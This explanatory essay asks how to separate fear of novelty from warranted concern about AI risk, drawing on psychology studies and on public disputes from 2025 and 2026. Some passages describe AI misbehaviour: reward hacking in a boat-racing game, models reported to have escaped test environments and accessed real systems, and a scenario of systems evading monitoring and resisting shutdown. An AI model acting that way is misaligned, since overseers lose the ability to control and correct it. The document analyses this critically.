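# How to tell irrational fear of new technology from warranted concern about AI

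## How fear of the new differs from warranted concern

Novelty fear is worry about a technology because it is new or unfamiliar, whatever the evidence of harm. Warranted concern is worry in proportion to the evidence about how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. New technologies have often alarmed the people who first lived with them, and many of those alarms proved unfounded. People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) are therefore often told that every new technology frightened somebody and that the fears came to nothing. This reply treats their warnings as novelty fear, while they see them as warranted concern. One person's worry can be a mix of both, so forecasters and policymakers need a way to tell how much of each is behind a warning.

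The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, both leading AI companies. He wrote on X that both were "gambling with our lives". Newton (2026) reported in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the post drew 159 million views. Public attention to AI risk surged over the following days, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

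James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" in an undated commentary, *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, and says that all the earlier ones proved wrong. In 1964 a magazine announced an age of famine, but an age of obesity followed. Writers in the early 1970s thought the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, but it now holds 8 billion. In 2019 a pundit said the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time, but Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years, by Lewis's figure.

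This is an argument from a track record. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within a chosen set of past cases, and taking the outside view means forecasting from a base rate before looking at the details of the case. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that proves unreal or far smaller than claimed, and a missed warning is a correct warning that nobody acted on in time. Lewis lists only what he counts as false alarms, so readers can't calculate a base rate from his list without knowing what he left out. The pandemic fits poorly on that list, because a deadly one did arrive soon after the forecast. Lewis also singles out nuclear weapons as the one technology that could cause existential catastrophe, so he concedes that people have been right at least once to fear an invention on that scale.

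Lewis's second argument is about motive. The question, he writes, is "not whether they are right, since they are not", but why people say such things. He points to films about nuclear war, a loss of faith in democratic government, and an internet where frightening stories win the largest audiences. Even if he is right about all of these influences, the danger could still be real.

### Biased people can be right

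Suppose a town lays a new kind of water pipe, and neither of two residents knows whether it leaks poison. One fears it because they distrust anything new. The other is calm because they have read the safety tests, which found nothing wrong.

| | The pipe leaks poison | The pipe is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Afraid because the pipe is new** | Biased and right, by luck | Biased and wrong |
| **Calm because the tests found nothing** | Unbiased and wrong, because the tests missed it | Unbiased and right |

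The first resident's temperament doesn't affect whether the pipe is poisonous. Warranted concern can also turn out to be mistaken. If the tests had shown a one in ten chance of poison, a resident who worried in proportion to that risk would have judged well, even though the pipe would most likely have been harmless. Calm can also be a bias, as it is in someone who trusts every new product on sight.

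The genetic fallacy is concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from. But origins do sometimes matter. Suppose a man who is afraid of all dogs says that the neighbour's dog bites. He would say so of any dog, so his claim gives a listener no information about this one. The listener should go on thinking that this dog is about as likely to bite as other dogs are, not less likely. If the man can also point to the postman's stitches, his fear becomes irrelevant, because the stitches would be there whether he was afraid or not.

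Showing that a belief came from bias counts against it when the believer has no evidence independent of that bias. Even then, it is a reason to disregard the believer's testimony, not to conclude that the opposite is true. Bias also affects what people notice. A man who fears dogs may remember one bitten postman and forget twenty who walked past unharmed, so even independent evidence from a biased source needs to be checked for what the source left out.

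The same reasoning applies to alarm in a whole population. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier departures or mass statements of the same kind since 2023. Jan Leike's 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI was nearly identical in substance and drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg attributes the latest reaction partly to the public having since turned against data centers and partly to an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a claim coming to seem plausible because people keep meeting it. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so neither the cascade nor the size of Coxon's audience is evidence of whether his claim is true. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, traces the reaction both to fear's power to attract attention and to real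 events earlier in the year.

### The exchange between Jack Clark and David Sacks

A dispute from October 2025 is a good test because one side stated its evidence and the other responded with a claim about motive. In a published speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, called himself "deeply afraid" and compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real creatures. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, answered on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture is when a company bends regulation to its own benefit. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "regulatory frenzy" in the states that was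 hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Suppose that Sacks was right about the motive. How much of Clark's case would be left?

Clark's creature in the bedroom is a metaphor and provides no evidence for his concern. His oldest piece of evidence would hold up regardless of anyone's interest in regulation, because it is recorded behaviour. In 2016, when he worked at OpenAI, he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, published a recording of an AI agent trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled in the middle of the course, crashing and catching fire, because running over the same barrel repeatedly earned more points. Clark also cited tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, in which signs of "situational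 awareness" had increased sharply: the model sometimes acted as though it knew what it was. Anthropic ran those tests and chose how to describe the results, so a sceptic can fairly ask for outsiders to repeat them. A sceptic can also fairly ask for outside confirmation of Clark's statement that AI tools were already writing sizeable pieces of the code for their successors.

The charge of self-interest would therefore weaken only part of the case, and the rest supports only a modest claim. The boat example shows that a system can pursue a score its makers chose badly, but it falls far short of showing that such a system will one day be impossible to stop.

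Clark and Sacks each offered an explanation of the other side's motives. Clark told his audience that many people "desperately want to believe" the machines are harmless, and that some spend heavily to spread that view. Sacks is a venture capitalist, as Lee (2025) notes in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, and venture capitalists make their money from the kind of company he said regulation was damaging. Because motives can be held against everyone in the dispute, we can't use them to decide whether the concern is warranted.

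The claim that worry about AI comes from the companies' financial interest can be tested. If it were true, people without that interest should worry less, and the companies' leaders should have started worrying only once they had something to sell. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, finds that neither is the case. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Amodei was debating the danger in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). This is strong evidence against the simple version of the claim, and also against Ball, who describes the extinction story in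 *We're all going to die, but not from AI* as one that the AI industry imposed.

It supports the warnings less than Alexander's title might suggest. Academics with no shares to sell can still overrate the importance of their own field or fear what is unfamiliar, and only separate experiments can show whether unfamiliarity is causing their concern. Agreement inside Anthropic is also weak evidence, because the company was founded by people who thought OpenAI careless about safety and, as Newton observes, its sense of doom attracts recruits. A hundred worried employees are therefore not a hundred independent judgments. The financial stakes have also grown. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

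The better remedy is evidence that outsiders can inspect. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argues that it would be reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. That is reasonable, but readers cannot weigh what only insiders have seen. It would help if the public forced companies like Clark's to publish what they know about misaligned systems, as he has asked. Since then, some evidence has come out. PBS reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The break-ins affected other organizations, which can examine their own machines, so people can learn what happened without trusting or sharing Clark's feelings.

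### Writing a worry down as a claim

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, shows that a sceptic can challenge a fear about AI without speculating about why people hold it. He accepts that people at the companies sincerely believe what they say, but he has never seen them explain convincingly how a superintelligent machine, even one with a motive, would manage to kill every human being. His objection is to one missing step in the argument, so a convincing account of that step would answer it.

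To argue at this level, people first have to break "worry about AI" into separate claims, since someone can hold one worry without another. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns against blind belief in the extinction scenario and in the same sentence takes economic and social upheaval seriously. Sceptics can split their own position in the same way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* divides the view in its title into a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it, so someone could accept the description and reject the prediction.

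The first step in checking any warning is to write down the predicted outcome, the causal steps that lead to it, its date and probability, and what evidence would count against the warning. Here are two common worries in that form.

| | AI-made misinformation swings an election | People lose control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | False content made with AI changes who wins a national election | People can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes, and most people die |
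| **Causal steps** | Someone makes the content; it reaches voters who might change their vote; they believe it; it moves more of them than older kinds of falsehood would have; the shift exceeds the winner's margin | Companies build systems more capable than people; some systems pursue goals nobody intended; tests and monitoring miss this; the systems gain enough access to resist shutdown; they cause deaths on that scale |
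| **Date** | By the end of 2028 | By September 2036 |
| **Probability** | 10%, as a placeholder | Above 10%, if Hubinger is right |
| **What would count against it** | Researchers trace such content in close elections and find that it moved fewer votes than the margin | Highly capable systems run for years with wide access and accept correction; outsiders find a reliable way to check a system's goals |

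We can test the worry that false content could swing an election by working out how many votes it would have to change. If a candidate wins a two-candidate race by one percentage point, half a percent of voters would have to switch sides to erase the lead, because each switch closes the gap by two votes. If the false content reached a tenth of voters, it would have to change the votes of one in twenty of the people it reached. Researchers can look for an effect of that size, and elections happen often enough to check the claim.

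Applying the form to loss of control shows that public estimates of the risk cover different outcomes and timeframes, so an official could not meaningfully average them. Hubinger's figure is for the death of everyone within ten years. The survey that Alexander cites asked about extinction or severe disempowerment, which is a broader outcome, and Alexander gives no date for it. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). That is a shorter timeframe than Hubinger's, and Christiano attached no number to the risk.

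Listing the steps also limits what probability one can reasonably give the disaster. The chance that all of them happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Five steps at 60% each give a total of about 8%. Sceptics like this arithmetic, but it can mislead because the later steps may be much more likely once the earlier ones have happened. If the first step has a 60% chance and each of the other four has a 90% chance given those before it, the total is about 39%. The calculation also leaves out any other way the same disaster could happen.

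Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a poor test of the second claim. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2036 also gives a 90% chance of none, so a quiet decade would hardly refute them. Testing the claim requires evidence about the steps in the argument for it. The break-ins of summer 2026 make it more likely that containment fails in practice, but they do little to answer Marcus, who doubts the last step.

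## Testing whether unfamiliarity is driving a judgment about AI

Experimenters can test whether unfamiliarity is causing someone's worry about a technology by making the technology seem older while keeping the facts about its dangers the same. If unfamiliarity is a cause, the person's judgment should soften.

*The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022) tried this with aerogel, an extremely light solid made by replacing the liquid in a gel with gas. Aerogel is obscure, so few people know how old it is. Participants were given a date for its first appearance that was either 15 years before or 15 years after their own birth. They then rated its impact on society from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive). Those given the earlier date rated it higher.

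The gap was small, at 0.25 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average), or about a quarter of a point on this scale. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who thought aerogel was older would give the better rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the date made no difference.

Even that may be too high. Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, repeated the experiment with 396 people and found a gap of 0.10, which could be chance. The margin of error runs from −0.10 to 0.30, so Wu's result is compatible with both no effect and the original result. The two experiments were almost the same size, and their average gap is about 0.17. Some of Wu's participants already knew of aerogel and may not have believed the date.

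Both of Wu's groups rated aerogel about one point above neutral. Neither group was afraid of it, though people may have liked the newer-seeming version slightly less. This result can't show how much of someone's alarm about AI comes from its newness, but it gives no reason to think that most of it does.

Smiley and Fisher's other three studies covered technologies that people already knew, more than 60 of them according to Nautilus' *Why Are People Biased Against New Technology?* (2022). People's age when a technology arrived strongly predicted what they thought of it. But these studies did not assign the arrival dates at random. A 60-year-old who dislikes smartphones remembers life without them, and that memory could bias their judgment or inform it. Fisher told Nautilus that with any single technology it is hard to know which. The sample is also a limitation, because all 2,454 adults came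 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and they are probably more at ease with technology than the average adult.

Fisher also sees some logic in favouring what has lasted, because time filters out what isn't worth keeping. Similarly, if aerogel has been in wide use since 1965 rather than 1995, its harms have had 30 more years to appear, so a sensible person might trust it slightly more. A stricter experiment would give both versions the same safety record and change only the date.

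### Preferring whatever is already there

Novelty fear overlaps with status quo bias, an unjustified preference for keeping things as they are. *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (Hartman, Doane and Woo, 1991) tested for this bias among California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The customers were told that their answers would help to set company policy. Each then chose among six combinations of reliability and price, one of which was their current service. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) report the results in *Anomalies*.

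| | Preferred the service they had | Preferred the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers with reliable service** | 60.2% | 5.7%, although it came with a 30% cut in rates |
| **Customers with unreliable service** | 58.3% | 5.8%, at a 30% rise in rates |

The groups differed little in income or electricity use, so it is hard to see why one would want reliability so much more than the other. Kahneman and colleagues concede that customers with frequent outages may have learned to cope with them, which would make preferring their current service partly reasonable. But they argue that habit can't explain similar results from experiments too short for habits to form. In one of these, people deciding how to invest an imaginary inheritance were more likely to choose an investment if the money was already in it. Beenstock, Goldin and Haitovsky, in *Response bias in a conjoint analysis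 of power outages*, also found pronounced resistance to change among Israeli households.

A preference for the familiar is not always a mistake. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) discusses an experiment in which students were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar and could swap. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord note that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which would not be an error. The preference becomes an error when someone judges an option better for the world because it is the current one. Much of the worry about AI is a judgment about what will happen to everyone, so it is open to this error.

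### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1980s the psychologist Paul Slovic described two main dimensions along which people perceive hazards. Dread covers how severe, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic a hazard seems. Unknown risk covers how new it is, how hard it is to observe, how delayed its effects are and how poorly laypeople and scientists understand it. A high dread rating may be warranted if a hazard could kill many people and nobody can control it. Worry that rises with unfamiliarity alone is more likely to be fear of novelty, although a poorly understood hazard justifies some extra caution.

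Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 300 Italian workers to rate seven digital hazards for dread and unfamiliarity. Only generative AI scored high on both. Yet for overall risk, the workers rated it and internet browsing lowest of the seven, below malware and stolen passwords. If unfamiliarity produced alarm, they should have rated generative AI near the top. For every hazard, workers who felt more dread also saw more risk, while unfamiliarity made little difference.

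That is good evidence against the idea that people fear whatever they don't understand. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, because the questionnaire presented generative AI alongside phishing and identity theft, with ChatGPT as an example. Few of the workers were likely thinking about machines that resist shutdown.

Other data suggest that dread and unfamiliarity are harder to separate than Slovic's scheme implies. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI, on nine qualities. One dimension, mainly dread, dominated the ratings. Slovic's scheme would place ratings of how new and how well known a risk is on the second dimension, but they were tied at least as closely to the first. *Public health crisis as a stress test*, which used American data on Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines for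 both, also found that the nine standard measures did not always sort into the two expected groups.

*Scale Development and Predictors of Fears Towards GenAI* (2026) describes a questionnaire on fears such as job loss, inequality and the loss of human autonomy, which 303 people completed. The answers formed a single scale, so people who feared one of these things tended to fear the others. A general unease about AI would produce that pattern, but so would a reasonable belief that AI will soon be very powerful, since all of these fears depend on AI being powerful. A questionnaire given once can't distinguish the two explanations. To do that, researchers would have to vary how they describe the technology and compare people's answers.

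### Checks that anyone can run

There are three simple ways to test whether unfamiliarity is driving a worry about AI. The examples use the worries about elections and loss of control.

| | AI-made misinformation swings an election | People lose control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Change the date** | Describe software that fakes photographs of candidates, as a product of the 1990s or of this year | Describe a little-known automatic system for running a power grid, as decades old or as new |
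| **Replace the AI** | Have paid staff write the same number of false posts and reach the same voters | Have a contractor do the work, one who is too fast to supervise, has aims of their own and has already broken into other companies' computers |
| **Compare users with non-users** | Ask people who make images with AI every week and people who never have | Ask programmers who hand long tasks to AI and programmers who don't |

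The date and replacement tests work best when each version goes to a different group, because someone who sees both will notice the difference and try to be consistent. A person checking their own judgment can write down an answer to one version before thinking about the other.

If people worry less about posts written by paid staff than about the same posts written by AI for the same audience, something about AI other than its effect on voters is adding to their worry. They might object that AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce, so there would be more of them. That objection is about quantity, which researchers can check, and not about novelty.

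The contractor is a less exact substitute, because a contractor can't make a thousand copies of themselves overnight. If people worry less about the contractor, they may be responding to a real difference. To correct for this, a tester can add the missing abilities to the contractor's description one at a time, and see whether people still judge the two cases differently when the descriptions differ only in the word "AI".

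Psychologists call people's reluctance to rely on algorithms for decisions "algorithm aversion," and *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* lists studies that have found it in health care and financial risk management. It differs from fear of novelty, since someone can distrust a machine that is 40 years old. But it can lead to the same mistake of holding the machine to a standard that nobody applies to the person it would replace.

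Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, show how much that standard matters. They asked Americans with management experience to decide whether a company should use AI to screen job applicants or approve loans. At the end of each case, participants learned that the AI treated men and women, or people of different races, unequally. The existing process was more unequal than the AI, but only some participants could find that out.

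In a study of about 500 managers, some read an opinion piece between their two cases. A piece that presented bias in AI as unavoidable lowered their recommendation to adopt the AI by 0.28 standard deviations compared with reading nothing. Another, which argued that a biased algorithm may still be fairer than the people it replaces, raised the recommendation by 0.19 standard deviations.

Showing managers the figures for the existing process raised their recommendation by 0.65 standard deviations, a much larger effect than either article had. In some of the analyses, reading that bias was unavoidable also made managers less interested in seeing those figures, which might have changed their minds.

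These results don't show that the managers feared novelty. Those who read the pessimistic article also expected more lawsuits, so some may have been protecting their companies. The comparison favoured AI because the researchers chose cases in which AI was less biased. If the existing process had been fairer, managers shown the same figures for AI should have turned against it. The experiment supports asking "compared with what?" whenever people worry about a technology that replaces an existing process. It is less useful for worries about loss of control, because the alternative to building a dangerous system may be not to build it.

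### Whether fear falls with exposure

If people are alarmed about AI because it is new, their alarm should fade as they get used to it. But the Pew Research Center reported in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, so concern grew while AI was becoming much more familiar.

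People also heard more bad news about AI in those years, which could have hidden a calming effect of familiarity. How unknown a hazard feels depends on more than how long it has been around, as vaccines show after generations of use. Wong and Yang (2023), in *Risk Perception of the COVID-19 Vaccines*, note that Americans placed vaccines low on both dread and unfamiliarity when researchers first mapped perceptions of them, but by 2016 saw them as more dreaded and more unknown.

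Comparing experts with the public gives the prediction more support. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew found that 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, against 15% of the AI experts it surveyed. The experts know the technology far better, but they also chose to make a career of it, so they may have been less concerned than most people before they learned much about it.

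Experts are optimistic about AI in general, but only about one in ten expected it to have a positive effect on elections, about the same share as among the public. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole reason the public expects little good in this area, because the people most familiar with AI expect about as little.

The unfamiliarity explanation also predicts that the strangest dangers will frighten people most. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested reactions to different accounts of AI risk in three online experiments with more than 10,000 Americans and Britons. According to a summary by DIZH, a Zurich research programme on digitalisation, participants worried more about immediate harms such as job loss and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity. Dramatic warnings about humanity's future did not displace their concern about present problems. This counts against the prediction, because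 job loss and discrimination are familiar problems even when AI causes them, whereas a machine that threatens humanity has no precedent. Participants may have thought the catastrophe less likely, but then they were weighing probability as well as strangeness.

Comparisons between users and non-users have the same weakness as the survey of experts. People who distrust AI avoid it, so non-users would be more worried even if using AI changed nobody's mind. A better study would give a randomly chosen half of a group of non-users access to AI for several months and measure both halves' worry before and after. If worry fell by the same amount in both halves, using AI had no effect. If it fell further among the new users, researchers should also ask them which worry had faded, because finding a chatbot pleasant and useful teaches someone very little about whether a far more capable system would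 accept correction.

### Alarm among the people who build AI

Unfamiliarity is least likely to explain alarm about AI among the people who build it. Coxon and Hubinger, for example, have probably spent more hours with these systems than most of the people who think the two are irrational.

The best reply is that people who are already worried about AI choose to work on AI safety. Suppose 50 of 1,000 young programmers already think AI could be catastrophic. If those 50 all take jobs in AI safety and the rest go elsewhere, everyone on the safety teams will be worried, but not because of anything they learned on the job. This reply is especially strong in Anthropic's case, given its origins.

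This objection has less force against people who entered the field for other reasons. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, before leaving Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He said he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. His fear came after long familiarity with the technology, the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliarity were causing it. But he is only one case, and others may have become calmer without making the news. The survey Alexander cites is broader evidence because it covers mostly academic researchers, few of whom can have belonged to a company's safety team.

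Researchers could settle more of this by surveying new employees about their beliefs on their first day and every year after. If people in safety jobs arrive worried and stay equally worried, the jobs attracted worried people but didn't make them more worried. If engineers who arrive with no strong view become more worried after seeing unreleased models, they are probably reacting to what they saw or to their colleagues. Comparing teams that work with the newest models to teams in the same building that don't would help separate these two influences.

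Insiders' alarm is therefore unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with today's AI. But unfamiliarity may still affect how they judge future systems. Nobody has experience of a machine that is more capable than people at everything, so even an engineer who knows current models thoroughly may react to the prospect of one partly because it is strange. Strangeness may also be part of why some engineers find the prospect exciting.

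### Biases that make people too calm

Checking only for fear of novelty would skew the result in AI's favour, because several biases make people underrate the dangers of a new technology. Bostrom and Ord note in their discussion of human enhancement that people accused of a bias against the new can accuse their critics of a bias in its favour.

Reis, Kim and colleagues (2025) found some support for that accusation in *The innovation bias*. In four experiments with 272 adults, they recorded how people moved a computer mouse while choosing between two options, such as a car and a self-driving car. The cursor's path tended to bend more towards the rejected option when that option was the innovative one. Reis and colleagues take this as a sign of attraction that people may not report. In three of the four experiments, people also chose the innovative option more often.

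When the choice was between a car and a horse-drawn carriage, the cursor bent towards the carriage, so people were not simply drawn to progress. They seem drawn to whatever departs from the ordinary, as long as it is not too strange. The choices had no consequences, and someone who would click on a picture of a self-driving car might hesitate to put a child in one. Still, these results fit badly with the idea that people instinctively recoil from new technology.

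Knowing about computers can make people overconfident. Carbone and colleagues asked workers inside and outside information technology how likely they were to suffer a cyberattack compared with people of the same age and expertise. Both groups thought themselves safer than average, and the bias was stronger among the IT workers. Their knowledge should not have accounted for the difference, because the question asked them to compare themselves with people of equal expertise. Some of them may really have been safer, though, since they reported taking more precautions.

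Money can bias even an honest person's judgment of risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a pattern that researchers have found for technologies from nuclear energy to genetically modified food: people who see a technology as more useful also tend to see it as safer. But usefulness doesn't make a technology safe. An investor or engineer who has good reasons to expect large benefits from AI may therefore feel that the risks are small without having examined them. It helps to write down an estimate of the risk before discussing the benefits.

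A judgment about AI can also rest on the assumption that things will go on as before. This is related to status quo bias, but it is a belief about the future rather than a preference, so a person can dislike how things are and still fail to imagine them changing. Someone who is calm about the risk of losing control of AI because no AI has ever escaped human control is extrapolating from systems much weaker than the ones in question. To test for this, they can write down what a system would have to do before they became worried, then check whether any system has done it. If one has and they feel no different, they should ask why.

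Once people have adopted a technology, status quo bias favors keeping it. Kahneman and colleagues describe how New Jersey began offering drivers cheaper car insurance with a limited right to sue. This policy was the default, and 83% of drivers took it. In an experiment comparing that arrangement with Pennsylvania's, 23% of people chose the full right to sue when they had to ask for it, and 53% kept it when it was the default. Similarly, a company that uses AI to run its accounts may keep using it after a warning that would have stopped the company from buying it.

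### How well debiasing works

Debiasing is any procedure meant to reduce the effect of a known bias on a judgment. Telling people to be fair does little, as Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). They gave students with strong views for or against the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't. Students who were told to be objective and unbiased still found the study on their own side more convincing, and their views became more extreme. Other students were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The bias disappeared in that group, though the experiment did not test how long the improvement lasted.

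In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues measured how long the effects of training against bias last. People either watched a training video or played a computer game that let them practise and gave them feedback on their mistakes. The training covered several common biases, including the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Immediately afterwards, the game had reduced bias by at least about 32% and the video by at least about 19%. At least two months later, the reductions were still about 24% and 19%.

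These gains are useful, but most of the bias remained. Neither trial tested fear of new technology, so the training may help less there. If it transferred fully, it would reduce the original aerogel effect by a third, leaving a gap of about 0.17 standard deviations.

The question that worked for the students is easy to ask, and it can test both worry and a lack of worry. Someone who became more worried when AI models broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 can ask how much less worried they would have become if the models had stayed inside. If the answer is not at all, they would have been worried whatever the models did. Someone who was unconcerned by the incidents can ask whether they would have cited a clean record as proof of safety.

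## Applying the reversal tests to AI

Someone can be used to AI and still prefer today's systems to weaker or stronger ones only because they are today's. The philosophers Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test to detect this kind of preference, which checks for unfamiliarity would miss. The test resembles the question that helped the students reading about the death penalty, except that people imagine the opposite of a change rather than the opposite of a finding.

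### Raising or lowering intelligence

Their main example is a safe and affordable genetic treatment that would make people more intelligent. Many people think it would do more harm than good. They expect cleverer people to get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons, or they expect the rich to keep the treatment for themselves. Some see no benefit even if everyone had it, since nobody would get ahead of anyone else. Nobody can calculate what the treatment would do to society over a century, so these judgments rest partly on intuition. The test is a way to check the intuition:

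1. Choose a quantity that the proposal would change, in this case average intelligence.
2. Ask someone who opposes raising it whether lowering it a little would be good.
3. If they say yes, they think the present level is too high, and nothing suggests status quo bias.
4. If they say no, they think the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. Ask why.
5. If they have no good reason, suspect that they prefer the present level because it is the present one.

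A level of intelligence is a local optimum if a small change in either direction would make things worse. Most levels are not local optima. If intelligence could settle at any of 100 levels and three of them were local optima, a level that nobody had chosen for its effects would have a 3% chance of being one of the three. People who think our current level is a local optimum should therefore give a reason for thinking so.

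People who oppose changing something in either direction sometimes have a good reason. Bostrom and Ord imagine a treatment that would make everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people of the present height, and being taller would bring no obvious benefit, so it is reasonable to leave height alone. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, gave no such reason when it discussed longer lives. It suggested that living too long might make life worth less, and wondered whether people should therefore undo some of the last century's gains in lifespan. It then said that it would not want shorter lives, but that it did not think the present lifespan ideal either.

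### Faster or slower AI

The test needs a specific quantity that someone could raise or lower, which "worry about AI" is not. The capability of the systems in use would work, as would the speed at which it grows.

Suppose a woman thinks that AI systems stronger than today's would do more harm than good. If she would like to go back to the systems of 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, she thinks AI has already gone too far, and she is not attached to the present. If she wouldn't, she should explain why today's systems are better than both weaker and stronger ones.

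Going back to 2022 is a big change, which makes her task easier. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less decisive for large changes. If the systems of 2022 were too weak and those of 2030 will be too dangerous, the best level lies somewhere in those eight years of progress, and it is not surprising that today falls within that range. A harder question for her is whether she would prefer the leading systems to be six months less advanced or six months more. If she thinks both would be worse, she is claiming that today's level of AI is the best one.

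The same question works for speed.

| View | Progress 10% faster | Progress 10% slower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **We may lose control of AI, so we should pause** | Bad | Good | No sign of status quo bias |
| **AI will cure diseases, so we should hurry** | Good | Bad | No sign of status quo bias |
| **Hurrying would be reckless and slowing down would be foolish** | Bad | Bad | Owes a reason why today's speed is best |

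People who campaign for a pause in AI development therefore pass the reversal test. The essay *AI pause the case for ASAP*, for example, argues for stopping now because the world is heading into danger. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because he values being "open to the unbidden". He seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now, so his view may also pass.

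Someone can pass the reversal test and still fear AI because it is new. A man who distrusts every new machine would pass easily, because the test detects attachment to the present and he would happily go back to 2022. To find out whether novelty is behind his worry, he would still need to imagine that AI had arrived at a different time, or that a person was doing what the AI does.

People who worry about AI's effect on elections usually pass the test too. Someone who opposes better tools for faking video, because voters might believe the results, would presumably welcome worse tools. The test is harder to pass for an official who defends the present rules on labelling AI-made campaign advertisements and thinks that either stricter or looser rules would do harm. The official may have a good answer, such as a trial in which stricter labels made voters distrust genuine footage and looser labels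 left them fooled by fakes.

### Reasons for keeping today's speed

Someone who rejects both faster and slower progress has to explain why. Bostrom and Ord discuss four answers that a defender of today's level of intelligence might give, and each has a counterpart for AI.

**Evolution has already found the best level.** This is a good answer for the size of the human heart relative to the body, because people with badly sized hearts would have left fewer descendants, but it is a poor answer for intelligence. Our surroundings have changed since our ancestors evolved. A sweet tooth, for example, helped them when food was scarce but now contributes to diabetes. A larger brain also has fewer drawbacks now that food is plentiful and surgeons can deliver babies whose heads are too big for the birth canal. Evolution may never have produced the right combination of mutations. It also favours the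 traits that leave the most descendants, whether or not those traits make people's lives go well.

No process has had time to tune the speed of AI progress in this way. The nearest equivalent is competition between companies, which rewards being first. *What happens after we stop AI* argues that competitive pressure should not decide how fast people develop AI. A defender of today's speed would have to show that the speed that is profitable for the companies also happens to be best for everyone else.

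**Changing would be too disruptive.** The metric system is better than American measurements, but the United States might still be wise not to switch. Bostrom and Ord reply that the disruption of adapting to higher intelligence would happen once, while the benefits would last, and that schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons. With AI, this objection applies better to an abrupt halt, which would leave half-built data centers idle, than to a gradual 10% change in speed. Someone who raises it is also claiming only that reaching a better speed isn't worth the disruption, not that today's speed is best.

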